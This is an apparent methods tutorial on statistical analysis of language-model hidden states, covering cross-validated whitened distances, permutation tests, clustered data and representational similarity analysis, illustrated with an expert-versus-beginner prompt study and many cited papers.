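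The main evidence for this distance comes from *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (Walther et al., 2016), which compared measures on simulations and four brain-imaging datasets. Whitening made every measure more reliable. Distances were substantially more reliable than classification accuracy, partly because accuracy reduces each prediction to right or wrong. Accuracy also stops being informative near 100%, which is why *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* used crossnobis distances. A classifier that separates two contexts by a language model's hidden states will often be that accurate too.

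*No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) found that crossnobis distances beat ordinary squared distances when noise was correlated between voxels, but not when it was independent. The comparison couldn't show how much of the gain came from whitening and how much from cross-validation.

### Why the covariance needs shrinkage

Whitening fails in directions with an estimated variance of zero, and the study has more of these directions when the covariance includes only the noise. Its 800 prompts fall into 80 combinations of context and question. Subtracting each combination's average leaves at most 720 independent deviations, so at least 3,376 of the 4,096 directions have no estimated variance. Even 720 overstates the amount of independent information, because a wording's peculiarities tend to recur across questions. For a shift averaged over all 40 questions, the noise estimate rests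 on 20 wording averages, which leave 18 independent deviations after each context's average is subtracted.

Shrinkage replaces the estimated covariance $\hat\Sigma$ with a mixture of itself and a simpler matrix, usually its own diagonal:

$$\tilde\Sigma = \lambda\,\mathrm{diag}(\hat\Sigma) + (1-\lambda)\,\hat\Sigma.$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves the covariance estimate unchanged, and setting $\lambda = 1$ keeps only the variance of each coordinate. If two coordinates each have a variance of 1 and happen to be perfectly correlated in a small sample, the estimated variance of their difference is zero. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the estimated correlation falls to 0.6 and the variance along that direction becomes 0.4, so a squared shift of 1 along it counts as 2.5. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the same shift would count as 10. The choice of $\lambda$ can therefore largely determine the result when data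 are scarce.

For fMRI, Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam recommend setting $\lambda$ to about 0.4. One of their simulations, modelled on a real experiment, had nearly four images per voxel (984 images for 257 voxels). The expert and beginner study has fewer than one deviation for every five dimensions, so there is little reason to expect 0.4 to suit it. The rsatoolbox documentation describes methods that choose $\lambda$ from the data. A simpler option is to set $\lambda$ to 1, which needs far less data, and check whether the conclusion changes at 0.4 and 0.8.

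The covariance should also be estimated from wordings outside the folds. Suppose the fold differences are (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and the researcher estimates the noise from them. The second coordinate appears to have no noise, so it receives an enormous weight, although the agreement could be chance. This method gives more weight to directions where the folds happen to agree than to those where they disagree, which makes the expected distance positive even with no true shift.

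A covariance from separate wordings doesn't have this problem, even if it is inaccurate, because the expected value is then $\delta^{\top}\tilde\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which is zero when $\delta$ is zero. But an inaccurate covariance changes the size of nonzero distances, so *Representational models* describes the crossnobis distance as an unbiased estimate of the true whitened distance only if the covariance is correct.

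### Evidence from language models

No published study appears to compute crossnobis distances on a language model's hidden states. The closest example is probably *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), which splits the contexts in which it measures tokens' states into halves, so that noise specific to one half drops out. But it uses the halves to calculate a covariance between two sets of measurements, not a distance between two conditions.

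Other studies apply the same idea to outputs. *DistDNA* (2026), which identifies models from their responses, gives a corrected distance that subtracts the estimated sampling variance, but its main results use the uncorrected distance. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses half of its trials to find the questions that irrelevant context harms most and the other half to measure the harm. Measuring the harm on the same trials used to select the questions would exaggerate it.

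Work on hidden states generally uses ordinary distances. *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested eight combinations of distance and normalisation, none of them cross-validated, and says there is no established way to compare the states of prompts with different lengths. *LPDS* (2026) computes a whitened distance from one state to a reference set of at most about 200 others, which is small enough to have the same covariance problem as the expert and beginner study.

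The proof that the estimator is unbiased requires only independent errors that average to zero, so it applies to prompts as well as brain scans. The claims about reliability and the recommended amount of shrinkage come from measurements of brain data, which researchers would have to repeat on hidden states. A researcher could start by splitting the wordings into two sets, computing the distances among several contexts in each, and checking whether whitening makes the two sets of distances agree more closely.

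### Building independent folds

In fMRI, folds are usually separate scanner runs. The standard reason, given in *Cortical changes during the learning of sequences of simultaneous finger presses*, is that noise in different runs can be treated as independent. Within a run, the blood response is slow enough that the responses to successive trials overlap. Running a language model twice on the same prompts doesn't create independent folds, because both runs give the same states. Multiplying the differences measured in the two runs would give the ordinary squared distance, with its full bias.

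The researcher therefore has to create independence by changing the prompts, and it matters which part changes. Earlier, the shift along a fixed direction $u$ had a variance of 4 between wordings, 1 between questions and 2 for their interaction. With 10 wordings and 40 questions, the expected excess over the true squared shift $\mu^2$ depends on what the folds have in common:

| What the folds share | Example | Expected excess |
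|---|---|---|
| Nothing | wordings 1–5 with questions 1–20, and wordings 6–10 with questions 21–40 | 0 |
| Questions | wordings 1–5 and wordings 6–10, each with all 40 questions | 0.025 |
| Wordings | questions 1–20 and questions 21–40, each with all 10 wordings | 0.4 |
| Both | the ordinary squared shift | 0.43 |

Splitting only the questions leaves 93% of the bias. Researchers who train classifiers can easily make this mistake because they routinely hold out questions and assume this makes the test independent.

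Noël's data on evaluation awareness suggest that the mistake can be as serious in real models. His directions hardly differed between halves of the questions, so cross-validating the distance over questions would have left it almost unchanged. The directions varied far more between framings. Given the shares of variance he reported, the dot product of two unit-length directions should be about 0.27 if their folds share neither framing, but about 0.67 if both folds use the same evaluation framing.

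Both folds can use all 40 questions if the researcher wants to describe only those questions, but the folds must not share questions if the claim covers other questions too. The design in the table's first row uses only half the prompts. To use the other half, the researcher can also pair wordings 1–5 on questions 21–40 with wordings 6–10 on questions 1–20, then average the products from the two pairings.

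The researcher also has to decide whether to average over questions before or after multiplying the shifts from the two folds. Averaging first measures the shift common to all questions. Averaging afterwards also counts shifts that differ between questions, for example if the expert context moves mathematics questions one way and history questions another, but it requires the same questions in both folds.

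Near-identical wordings belong in the same fold, since "The user is new to this subject" and "This user is new to the subject" will differ from the average in nearly the same way. *Lightning OPD 2.0* (2026), which presents a method for training one model with guidance from another, similarly keeps all responses to the same prompt in one fold. The paper notes that this prevents a response from influencing its own prediction, but doesn't by itself identify what the recurring component is.

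### Words that recur in every fold

Cross-validation removes only what differs between folds. If every expert wording contains "expert" and no beginner wording does, that word's effect on the representation is part of $\delta$, and using more folds does not remove it.

A state might have three coordinates, one that responds to the user's knowledge, one to the word "expert" and one to the phrase "twenty years". If both folds use "expert", their differences might each be (1, 3, 0), which gives a dot product of 10. Nine of that 10 comes from the word and would remain even if the model had inferred nothing about the user. If one fold instead uses "has worked in the field for twenty years", its difference might be (1, 0, 3). The dot product is then 1, which comes entirely from the knowledge coordinate.

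*Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* uses folds in a similar way, with each recording session as a fold. It multiplies the difference between two fingers' patterns in one session by the same difference in another, so the distance captures only what was stable across sessions. With prompts, the researcher can choose what has to stay stable by choosing how the folds differ.

To remove the effect of a particular word, the wordings have to be sorted by vocabulary instead of split at random. If five of the 10 expert wordings contain "expert", 10 of the 45 pairs have the word on both sides, so averaging over all pairs retains 22% of its squared effect. Putting those five wordings in one fold and the other five in another removes that effect. The beginner wordings need to be split the same way, with "new to this subject" in one fold and "opened a first textbook last week"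 in the other. Two folds double the noise variance, so four or five vocabulary groups are better if the researcher can write them. Comparing products within a vocabulary group with products between groups also gives a rough idea of how much of the shift depends on particular words.

Some alternative explanations remain even with good vocabulary groups. Related phrases such as "expert" and "worked in the field" may affect the representation similarly because they tend to appear in similar texts. If all the expert wordings are longer or more formal than the beginner ones, that difference is present in every fold. The expert wordings may also share an implication other than knowledge, such as that the user is older or has a job.

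The researcher can test for an effect of age or employment by changing the sentence to "has worked in an unrelated field for twenty years". If this moves the state away from the beginner context by nearly as much, in nearly the same direction, the shift probably isn't about knowledge of the subject. The researcher can also compute the distance between two irrelevant contexts, such as living near a station and living near a harbour, using the same number of wordings and the same fold design. The true distance between these is unlikely to be exactly zero either, so finding that the expert-beginner distance is well above the station-harbour distance is more informative than finding that it is above zero.

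## Testing a shift by permutation

A cross-validated distance averages zero when the contexts don't differ, but a single estimate will almost always be somewhat above or below zero. The researcher needs to know how often a distance as large as the observed one would arise by chance. A permutation test can estimate this from the study's own data, but only if the researcher shuffles the right labels, and most serious mistakes occur in choosing them.

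### From shuffles to a p-value

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a statistic, such as the average shift along a fixed direction $u$ or the cross-validated distance.
2. State the null hypothesis, which is the claim the test tries to reject.
3. Find the labels that are exchangeable under it, meaning that swapping them wouldn't change the joint distribution of the data if the null hypothesis were true.
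4. Shuffle those labels $B$ times and recompute the statistic each time.
5. Count the number $b$ of shuffled values that are at least as large as the observed one, and compute

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}.$$

If 4 of 999 shuffles reach or exceed the observed value, $p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005$. The added 1 counts the real arrangement of the labels. Under the null hypothesis, the real arrangement is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 5 in 1,000 chance of being in the top five.

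Without the added 1, a result that no shuffle reached would have a p-value of zero, wrongly implying that it is impossible under the null hypothesis, which allows the real arrangement too. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that using $b/B$ with 20 shuffles and a 5% threshold gives a false positive rate of 9.5%. If a study tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes will have a p-value of exactly zero even if none has any effect, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them. A study that tests thousands of coordinates of a hidden state has the same problem.

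A reported p-value can also be smaller than the number of shuffles allows. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) added two directions to a model's activations, measured how much their order mattered, and repeated the measurement with 100 pairs of random directions. The observed value fell at the 8th percentile, so about 8 random pairs scored as low and the p-value should be about 9/101, or 0.09. The paper reports $p < 0.0001$, although 100 draws can't give a value below 1/101. It may have compared the observed value with the average of the random pairs, which doesn't test whether the observed value is unusual among them.

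### Swapping labels within wording pairs

In the expert and beginner study, each expert sentence has a beginner partner with the same frame. If context had no effect, the labels "expert" and "beginner" within each pair would be arbitrary, and swapping them would only reverse the sign of the pair's shift. The researcher can therefore average each pair's shifts over the 40 questions and flip the signs of the 10 averages. Ronald Fisher proposed this test for paired data in 1935, as *More Efficient Exact Group-Invariance Testing* (2022) notes.

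Suppose the 10 average shifts along $u$ are 3.8, 0.8, 5.2, −0.6, 2.4, 1.6, 6.2, −1.2, 3.0 and 2.0, with a mean of 2.32. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible patterns of signs, few enough to try them all. Seven patterns, including the real one, give a mean of at least 2.32, so the one-sided p-value is 7/1,024, or 0.007. The full list already includes the real pattern, so there is no need to add 1 to the counts.

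With 10 pairs, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/1,024, or about 0.001. Drawing 10,000 random sign patterns can't lower this minimum, because only 1,024 different patterns exist. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs at least five pairs. A two-sided test doubles the minimum p-value, since reversing every sign gives a mean of the same size. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) applies sign flips to eight parts of a dataset, so its smallest possible p-value is 2/256, or about 0.008.

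The test also works with distances. Let $d_w$ be the difference vector for wording pair $w$, averaged over questions, and let $s_w$ be its sign in one pattern. Then

$$\Bigl\lVert \sum_w s_w d_w\Bigr\rVert^2 = \sum_w \lVert d_w\rVert^2 + \sum_{w\neq v} s_w s_v\, d_w^{\top}d_v.$$

The left side is proportional to the ordinary squared distance, and the last term is proportional to the cross-validated distance with each pair as its own fold. The remaining term is the same for every sign pattern, so both distances give the same p-value. The ordinary distance's upward bias therefore doesn't affect the p-value, though it still exaggerates the size of the shift. Reversing all 10 signs leaves either distance unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002.

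The allowed shuffles must form a mathematical group, so performing two of them in a row always gives another allowed shuffle. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (2019) explains that the proof that the test is valid depends on this requirement. Discarding shuffles because they resemble the real labels would violate it.

### Two null hypotheses that are easy to confuse

Swapping context labels tests whether the expert and beginner prompts differ in any systematic way, so a word that appears in every expert sentence can be enough to reject the null hypothesis.

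Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026) encountered this problem with benchmark questions in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* They labelled eight subjects, such as anatomy, as knowledge and eight others, such as abstract algebra, as reasoning. In all five models they tested, a classifier trained on hidden states predicted the label of subjects left out of its training data, with p-values of 0.0042 or less. But a matching classifier trained only on the prompts' text did nearly as well. Its macro-F1, an accuracy measure averaged over the two classes, was 0.755, compared with 0.773 to 0.825 for the hidden states, and the difference wasn't significant in any model. The null hypothesis was false, perhaps only because questions about anatomy and algebra use different words.

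Tests on outputs can have the same weakness. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) samples responses to an original prompt and an edited one, then shuffles them under the null hypothesis that both sets come from the same distribution. A harmless paraphrase also changes the response distribution slightly, so with enough responses the test could reject the null hypothesis for it.

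To test whether the expert edit does more than a harmless one, the researcher has to swap a different pair of labels, those of the expert prompt and the matched paraphrase of the beginner prompt. If the expert edit were just another harmless edit, these two prompts would be exchangeable, and swapping them would reverse the sign of the paired difference $\Delta_q$, the squared shift from the expert edit minus the squared shift from the paraphrase. The researcher averages $\Delta_q$ over the 40 questions for each wording pair, then compares the mean of the 10 averages with the means obtained under other patterns of sign flips. Starting from the beginner prompt in five pairs and from the expert prompt in the other five prevents a bias if one context's wordings vary more than the other's. To test direction instead of size, the researcher can compare how far the expert edit and the paraphrase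 move the state along $u$.

The choice between these hypotheses can change a study's conclusion. Yang and colleagues repeated an earlier test of racial bias in pain treatment recommendations and found five significant demographic effects. In four of the five cases, a harmless edit also had a significant effect.

### Why 400 prompts are not 400 observations

The study has 400 prompts in each context. Shuffling all 800 labels independently can make the observed difference look extreme even if the context has no effect, because each wording appears in 40 prompts, all in the same group. Shuffling scatters those 40 across both groups, so the wording's peculiarities mostly cancel in the shuffled data but not in the real data.

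In the earlier example, variances of 4, 1 and 2 gave the mean shift a true standard error of 0.66. If the researcher instead flips the signs of the 400 individual shifts independently, the shuffled means have a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{7/400}$, or about 0.13. If the departures are normally distributed, a two-sided test at the 5% level would then reject a true null hypothesis about 69% of the time.

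Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad showed the effect on real hidden states by dividing their 16 subjects alphabetically, a split that should be arbitrary for a model. When questions from every subject appeared in both the training and test data, and the shuffles treated questions as independent, a classifier for OLMo 3 7B scored 0.802 (p = 0.0001). When they held out and shuffled whole subjects, the score fell to 0.574 (p = 0.228).

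Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, compared GPT-2's states across three types of prompt, with 15 prompts of each type and 60 generated tokens per prompt. For one measure, a test that treated tokens as independent was significant in 80% of 20 runs, but a test on prompt averages was significant in only 5%. Korun attributes the whole gap to falsely assuming that tokens are independent. Some of the token-level results could still reflect real effects, because a test with 15 prompts per group will miss many real effects.

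Flipping signs by wording pair solves the problem for wordings, but not for a claim about new questions. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) develops tests for data grouped in more than one way, and reports that its main procedure can be conservative when few shuffles are available.

### Shuffling within families of models

A similar problem occurs when observations belong to families. Holmström and colleagues asked whether four measures of how much a model shares representations across languages could predict cross-lingual transfer. Cross-lingual transfer is how well a model trained on a task in English performs that task in other languages. Their 21 models came from only five families, and models in the same family have similar architecture and training data.

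They ran two permutation tests on each correlation, with 10,000 shuffles per test. One test shuffled the transfer scores among all 21 models, and the other shuffled them only within each model family.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with transfer | p, free shuffling | p, within families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | whether a token's nearest neighbours come from other languages | 0.90 | .0001 | .014 |
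| ANC | how individual neurons respond to translations of the same sentence | 0.84 | .0001 | .405 |
| λ | how often a token fits another language's cluster better than its own | 0.52 | .018 | .056 |
| CKA | the overall geometry of translated sentences | 0.14 | .558 | .931 |

The p-value for ANC rose from .0001 with free shuffling to .405 with shuffling within families, although the models and correlation were the same. Free shuffling breaks up the families, so differences between families count as evidence for the measure. Shuffling within families keeps those differences in every shuffled dataset, so the shuffled correlations are high too. About 40% of them were at least as high as the observed 0.84.

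The test shows that differences between families are enough to explain the overall correlation. ANC may still be related to transfer within families. In three of the four families with more than one model, the correlation was between 0.70 and 1.00, while in the fourth it was −0.70. These figures are imprecise because each family has only five models.

Studies of context need the same restriction when their prompts fall into groups. *Don't Change My View*, a 2025 paper on auditing models for ideological bias, compares two system prompts by shuffling responses only within each task prompt, so differences between tasks can't affect the result. In the expert and beginner study, one author might have written most of the expert sentences and another most of the beginner ones. A difference in writing style could then look like an effect of context if labels were shuffled freely. Swapping labels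 only between sentences by the same author would avoid this.

### Detecting a change in spread

A difference of means can miss a context that changes how much the states vary. Suppose that along one direction the beginner states are −1 and 1 and the expert states are −3 and 3. Both averages are zero, although the expert states are three times as spread out. The energy distance can detect this. For independent expert states $X$ and $X'$ and independent beginner states $Y$ and $Y'$, it is

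$$2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert.$$

In the example, the average distance between contexts is 3. The averages within contexts, which include each state's zero distance to itself, are 3 and 1. The energy distance is therefore $6-3-1 = 2$.

Kernel statistics work similarly, but replace distance with a similarity $k$ that is 1 for identical states and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The most common one, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is

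$$\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y).$$

The researcher has to choose the distance over which $k$ falls. If it is too large, all states look alike, and if it is too small, none do. Researchers often use the median distance between states.

Either statistic can replace the difference of means in a permutation test, but a rejection then doesn't necessarily imply that the means differ. The researcher may only have written more varied sentences for experts than for beginners. The difference of means is better for testing a claim about a shift, preferably with equal numbers of wordings in each context. If the numbers are unequal and only the spread differs, freely shuffling the labels can produce too many false positives even with the difference of means.

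### Searching over layers, positions and features

A researcher who tests 32 layers at the 5% level and reports the best one has an 81% chance of a false positive if the layers are independent. Nearby layers have similar states, so the real figure is lower but hard to calculate.

The maximum statistic accounts for searching across layers. For each shuffle, the researcher applies the same labels to every layer, computes the statistic at each one, and keeps the largest value. The researcher then compares the observed maximum with these shuffled maxima. Using the same shuffle for every layer preserves the correlation between layers. The method extends to searches over positions, features or any other choice, as long as each shuffle repeats the whole search.

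Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad searched between 96 and 192 sites per model, taking three kinds of activation from each layer. They repeated the search for all 12,870 ways to split 16 subjects into two groups of eight. Their ratio of the difference in means to the variance within groups was significant at the 1% level in three of the five models. But when they repeated the search on two other sets of tasks, no model had the same best site on all three sets. A significant maximum is therefore evidence of a difference at some site, but it doesn't establish which site matters.

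A search can also make real effects hard to find. As a check, they added an artificial site with a known difference between two arbitrary groups of subjects and reran their comparison with prompt text. Even with a difference of four standard deviations, the search did not select the artificial site in any of 10 attempts. A non-significant result from a search like this is therefore weak evidence of no effect.

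The maximum also depends on how the researcher scales the statistic. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) compared Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct's answers to introspective questions with its answers to practical requests, such as a request for a tomato soup recipe. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as thousands of features, only a few of which are usually active. Among about 32,000 features, the largest difference in average activation was 31.55. In 200 shuffles, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005.

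They used the raw difference because dividing each difference by the standard deviation across features made the maximum larger with shuffled labels than with the real ones. This happens when shuffling shrinks the standard deviation by a larger factor than it shrinks the maximum difference. For example, suppose the real labels give a maximum of 30 and a standard deviation of 2, while the shuffled labels give a maximum of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The scaled maximum is then 15 with the real labels and 30 with the shuffled ones.

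Layers often need scaling because their activations can differ greatly in size, and the layer with the largest activations would otherwise determine the maximum across layers. The researcher can compute each layer's scale once from neutral prompts and use it in every shuffle.

The maximum came from a feature that ranked 15th on the study's main score. The top-ranked feature had a difference of 11.87, which is also far outside the range of 0.60 to 3.34 that held 95% of the shuffled maxima. But Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen shuffled individual answers, even though the model had produced 100 answers to each of only 40 prompts, so the shuffled maxima are probably too small. The null hypothesis was also implausible, because they had selected the introspective answers for their philosophical vocabulary, and such answers were unlikely to activate the same features as instructions for changing a tyre.

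### Reporting the size of the shift

With enough data, even a trivial shift becomes statistically significant. If a language model wrote 10,000 independent pairs of wordings, each used with a different question, the standard error in the running example would be about 0.026. A true shift of 0.1 would then be nearly four standard errors from zero, although the researcher decided earlier that a shift must be at least 2 to matter.

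P-values are also a poor way to compare effects, especially when they are already as small as the number of shuffles allows. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) looked for questions about images that models answered no more accurately with the image than without it. With three models, 20.2% of questions met this criterion, compared with an average of 17.0% after shuffling, an excess of 3.2 percentage points. Leaving out one model raised the excess to 7.7 points. Both results had a p-value of 0.001, the smallest possible with 999 shuffles.

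A study should therefore report the observed shift, the average shift after shuffling and a confidence interval. The researcher can get the interval from the sign-flip test by subtracting a candidate value from every shift, repeating the test, and keeping each candidate that a two-sided test at the 5% level doesn't reject. For the 10 shifts listed earlier, the interval runs from about 0.6 to 4.0. The p-value of 0.007 is good evidence that the average shift is above zero, but the interval includes values well below 2, so the average shift may be too small to matter.

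When there are few wordings, it helps to set a minimum effect size before seeing the data. For comparisons with few possible shuffles, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) bases the finding on whether the effect exceeds such a threshold, and treats the permutation test as supporting evidence.

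## Comparing the geometry of states across contexts

The average shift can be zero even when a context moves every state. Suppose describing the user as an expert moves the states of 20 easy questions one way and those of 20 hard questions the opposite way by the same amount. The movements cancel in the average, but the distances between the easy-question and hard-question states change. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) detects such changes by comparing tables of distances. However, its most common form misses the simplest effect a context can have, a shift that is the same for every question.

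### Building and comparing the matrices

Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe the basic procedure for brain recordings. Applied to one context of the expert and beginner study, it has four steps:

1. Compute the distance between the states of every pair of questions, and enter it in a table with a row and a column for each question. This table is the dissimilarity matrix. Forty questions give 780 different distances.
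2. Build a hypothesis matrix, which has the same rows and columns but contains the distances that a hypothesis predicts. If the hypothesis is that the model separates questions by difficulty, an entry is 0 for two equally difficult questions and 1 otherwise.
3. Correlate the 780 measured distances with the 780 predicted ones.
4. Test the correlation by shuffling the question labels of one matrix.

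For example, suppose two easy questions are a distance of 2 apart, two hard questions are 3 apart, and the four easy-hard pairs are 4, 5, 6 and 7 apart. The correlation between these distances and the difficulty hypothesis is 0.83. But there are only three ways to divide four questions into two pairs, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/3.

Most hypotheses predict only which distances are larger, so Nili and colleagues recommend correlating ranks. They recommend Kendall's $\tau_A$ when some hypotheses predict many equal distances and others make finer predictions. This coefficient is the number of pairs of entries that both matrices put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, including ties. Other rank correlations are more likely to favour a crude hypothesis over a more detailed one that is true.

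### Shuffling questions instead of distances

A shuffle has to reorder whole questions, so that each question's row and column in the distance matrix move together. *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* shuffled the labels of screen locations this way 1,000 times, recomputing the correlation between neural and physical distances each time. Shuffling the 780 distances separately would be wrong because each question contributes to 39 of them.

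The error can be large. Suppose some questions lie far from all the others, so that each distance is a sum of two numbers, one for each question, $D_{ij} = a_i + a_j$, and the hypothesis has the same form, $H_{ij} = b_i + b_j$. The correlation between the two matrices then equals the correlation between the 40 values of $a$ and the 40 values of $b$. If $a$ and $b$ are unrelated, this correlation has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{39}$, or 0.16. Treating the 780 distances as independent gives 0.036 instead, and a two-sided test at the 5% level would then find a false relationship about 66% of the time.

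Shuffling whole questions, within each benchmark if there are several, avoids this error. For a confidence interval, *Statistical inference on representational geometries* recommends sampling whole items with replacement and excluding distances between copies of the same item.

### Why separate matrices miss a uniform shift

The most direct way to compare contexts is to build a distance matrix for each and compare the matrices. *Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored to the discrimination required* did this with brain recordings to test whether the distances between categories changed with the task. This design can support a claim about how far apart the categories are, but not a claim that the context moved the states.

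If the expert context adds the same vector $v$ to the state of every question, the distance between questions $i$ and $j$ becomes

$$\lVert (h_i + v) - (h_j + v)\rVert = \lVert h_i - h_j\rVert.$$

If a context adds the same vector to every state, that vector cancels when one state is subtracted from another, however long it is. The distance matrices for the expert and beginner contexts are therefore identical, and a researcher who compared them would conclude that the context had no effect. Whitened and cross-validated distances have the same limitation because they also use only differences between states. Rotating all the states together also leaves Euclidean distances unchanged.

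Cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity, changes misleadingly under a uniform shift. Suppose three questions have states P = (1, 1), Q = (4, 1) and R = (1, 3), and the shift adds (10, 0) to each.

| Pair | Euclidean distance, before and after | Cosine distance before | Cosine distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 3.0 | 0.143 | 0.0002 |
| P and R | 2.0 | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| Q and R | 3.6 | 0.463 | 0.019 |

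The cosine distances shrink, and P is now closer to Q than to R, although the differences between the questions are the same as before. For a long $v$, the cosine distance is approximately

$$\frac{\lVert P_v(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2}{2\lVert v\rVert^2},$$

where $P_v$ removes the component along $v$. Differences along the direction of the shift therefore almost disappear from the matrix. A researcher could mistake this for evidence that the model had stopped distinguishing P from Q. Centring each context separately prevents the mistake but removes the uniform shift.

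### Putting both contexts in one matrix

A joint matrix has a row for every combination of question and context. *Content-specific activity in frontoparietal and default-mode networks during prior-guided visual perception* used a 99 × 99 joint matrix for brain scans covering 33 images in each of three conditions. The expert and beginner study would have an 80 × 80 matrix with 3,160 pairwise distances. Of these, 780 are between two expert states, 780 between two beginner states, and 1,600 between an expert state and a beginner state.

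The distances between contexts contain the information that separate matrices lack. With a uniform shift,

$$\lVert (h_i + v) - h_j\rVert^2 = \lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2 + 2v^{\top}(h_i - h_j) + \lVert v\rVert^2.$$

The middle term changes sign when $i$ and $j$ swap, so it cancels in the average over all pairs. If the average squared distance between different questions is 100 within each context and $\lVert v\rVert^2$ is 4, the average between contexts is 104. The 40 entries that compare a question with itself under the other context each have a squared distance of exactly 4.

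In real data, these entries also reflect differences in wording, so the researcher should cross-validate them over wordings. Once cross-validated, the joint matrix is no better at detecting a uniform shift than the cross-validated distance between the contexts, but it also shows whether the questions moved relative to one another.

### Words, length and format as competing hypotheses

To test whether the context's meaning or its wording caused the shift, the rows of the matrix should be the 20 system prompts, with each state averaged over the 40 questions. A matrix with questions as rows can't separate the two explanations. The prompt matrix has 190 distances, 90 within a context and 100 between contexts. The context hypothesis predicts a distance of 0 within a context and 1 between contexts. The researcher can build rival matrices of predicted distances from the share of words two prompts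 don't have in common, the difference in their lengths, and whether their formats differ.

It is best to choose wordings for which the hypotheses disagree. Consider four prompts:

- E1: "The user is an expert in this subject"
- E2: "They have worked in the field for twenty years"
- B1: "The user is new to this subject"
- B2: "They opened a first textbook last week"

| Pair | Context | Words not shared | Difference in length (words) |
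|---|---|---|---|
| E1 and E2 | 0 | 0.87 | 1 |
| B1 and B2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| E1 and B1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| E2 and B2 | 1 | 0.93 | 2 |
| E1 and B2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| E2 and B1 | 1 | 0.93 | 2 |

If distances between contexts are larger than those within contexts, shared words are a poor explanation, because E1 shares the most words with B1. Length could still explain this, since prompt lengths differ by an average of 1.5 words between contexts but only 0.5 within them. Adding a few words to the beginner prompts would remove this confound.

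With all 20 prompts, the researcher can fit a regression that predicts the measured distances from all the hypothesis matrices together. Squared distances suit this best because they add up across perpendicular directions. To test the coefficient for context, the researcher can repeatedly swap the context labels within matched pairs of prompts and rebuild the context matrix each time, but the test is only approximate if context is correlated with length or format. If every expert prompt is a sentence and every beginner prompt is a form field, the context and format matrices are identical, so no regression can separate the two effects.

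*Picking BERT's Brain* (Lepori and McCoy, 2020) tested competing hypotheses about how context affects BERT's state for the verb "is" or "are". In "The doctors by the cars are ugly", the subject is "doctors", although "cars" is closer to the verb. Each hypothesis was a standard word vector for the verb joined to one for a noun. All of them included the verb, so the difference between "is" and "are" couldn't favour any one of them. The average correlation with BERT's matrix was 0.524 for the subject, 0.478 for the other noun and 0.440 for a random noun that wasn't in the sentence. Most of the 0.524 therefore requires no information about the subject. The reported p-values (below 0.001) are probably too small, because the test treated 100 samples of 200 sentences as independent, even though they were drawn from only 1,863 sentences and each sentence appeared in about 11 samples on average.

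When two hypotheses overlap, leaving out some pairs of inputs can separate them. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small transformers on inputs that combined two colours with four shapes, giving each combination its own output label. One hypothesis matrix counted the attributes that two inputs shared, and the other recorded whether they had the same label. If all labels are equally common, the two matrices have a correlation of about 0.71, because inputs with the same label share both attributes. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the same-label pairs, and still found that the states were organised by shared attributes early in training. In the expert and beginner study, the researcher could similarly leave out pairs in which both prompts contain "expert".

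### An early application to in-context examples

Yousefi, Betthauser and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding In-Context Learning*, used RSA to study how examples in a prompt change the states of Llama-2 70B and Vicuna-1.3 13B. In one task, the models saw points on a line and had to complete another point on it. The 256 prompts covered 16 lines and contained two to eight points each. Two points determine a line, so any others served as extra examples. The researchers hypothesized that prompts about lines with the same slope would produce similar states.

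To get one state per prompt, Yousefi and colleagues took the largest value of each coordinate across all tokens, then standardised the coordinates and computed cosine similarities. As they added points, the models' errors fell and the match with the slope hypothesis improved in four of the five layers tested, but not in the first. Averaging over tokens instead gave the same pattern, with generally lower correlations.

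This result doesn't show that the models represented slope. There were eight slopes, so if the prompts were evenly divided, nearly half of the pairs with the same slope were about the same line and contained numbers from the same range. Longer prompts also add more of these numbers to the pooled state. The lack of improvement in the first layer suggests that the number tokens alone don't explain the result, but later layers could still represent the range of the numbers without the slope. An alternative hypothesis matrix based on that range would have tested this.

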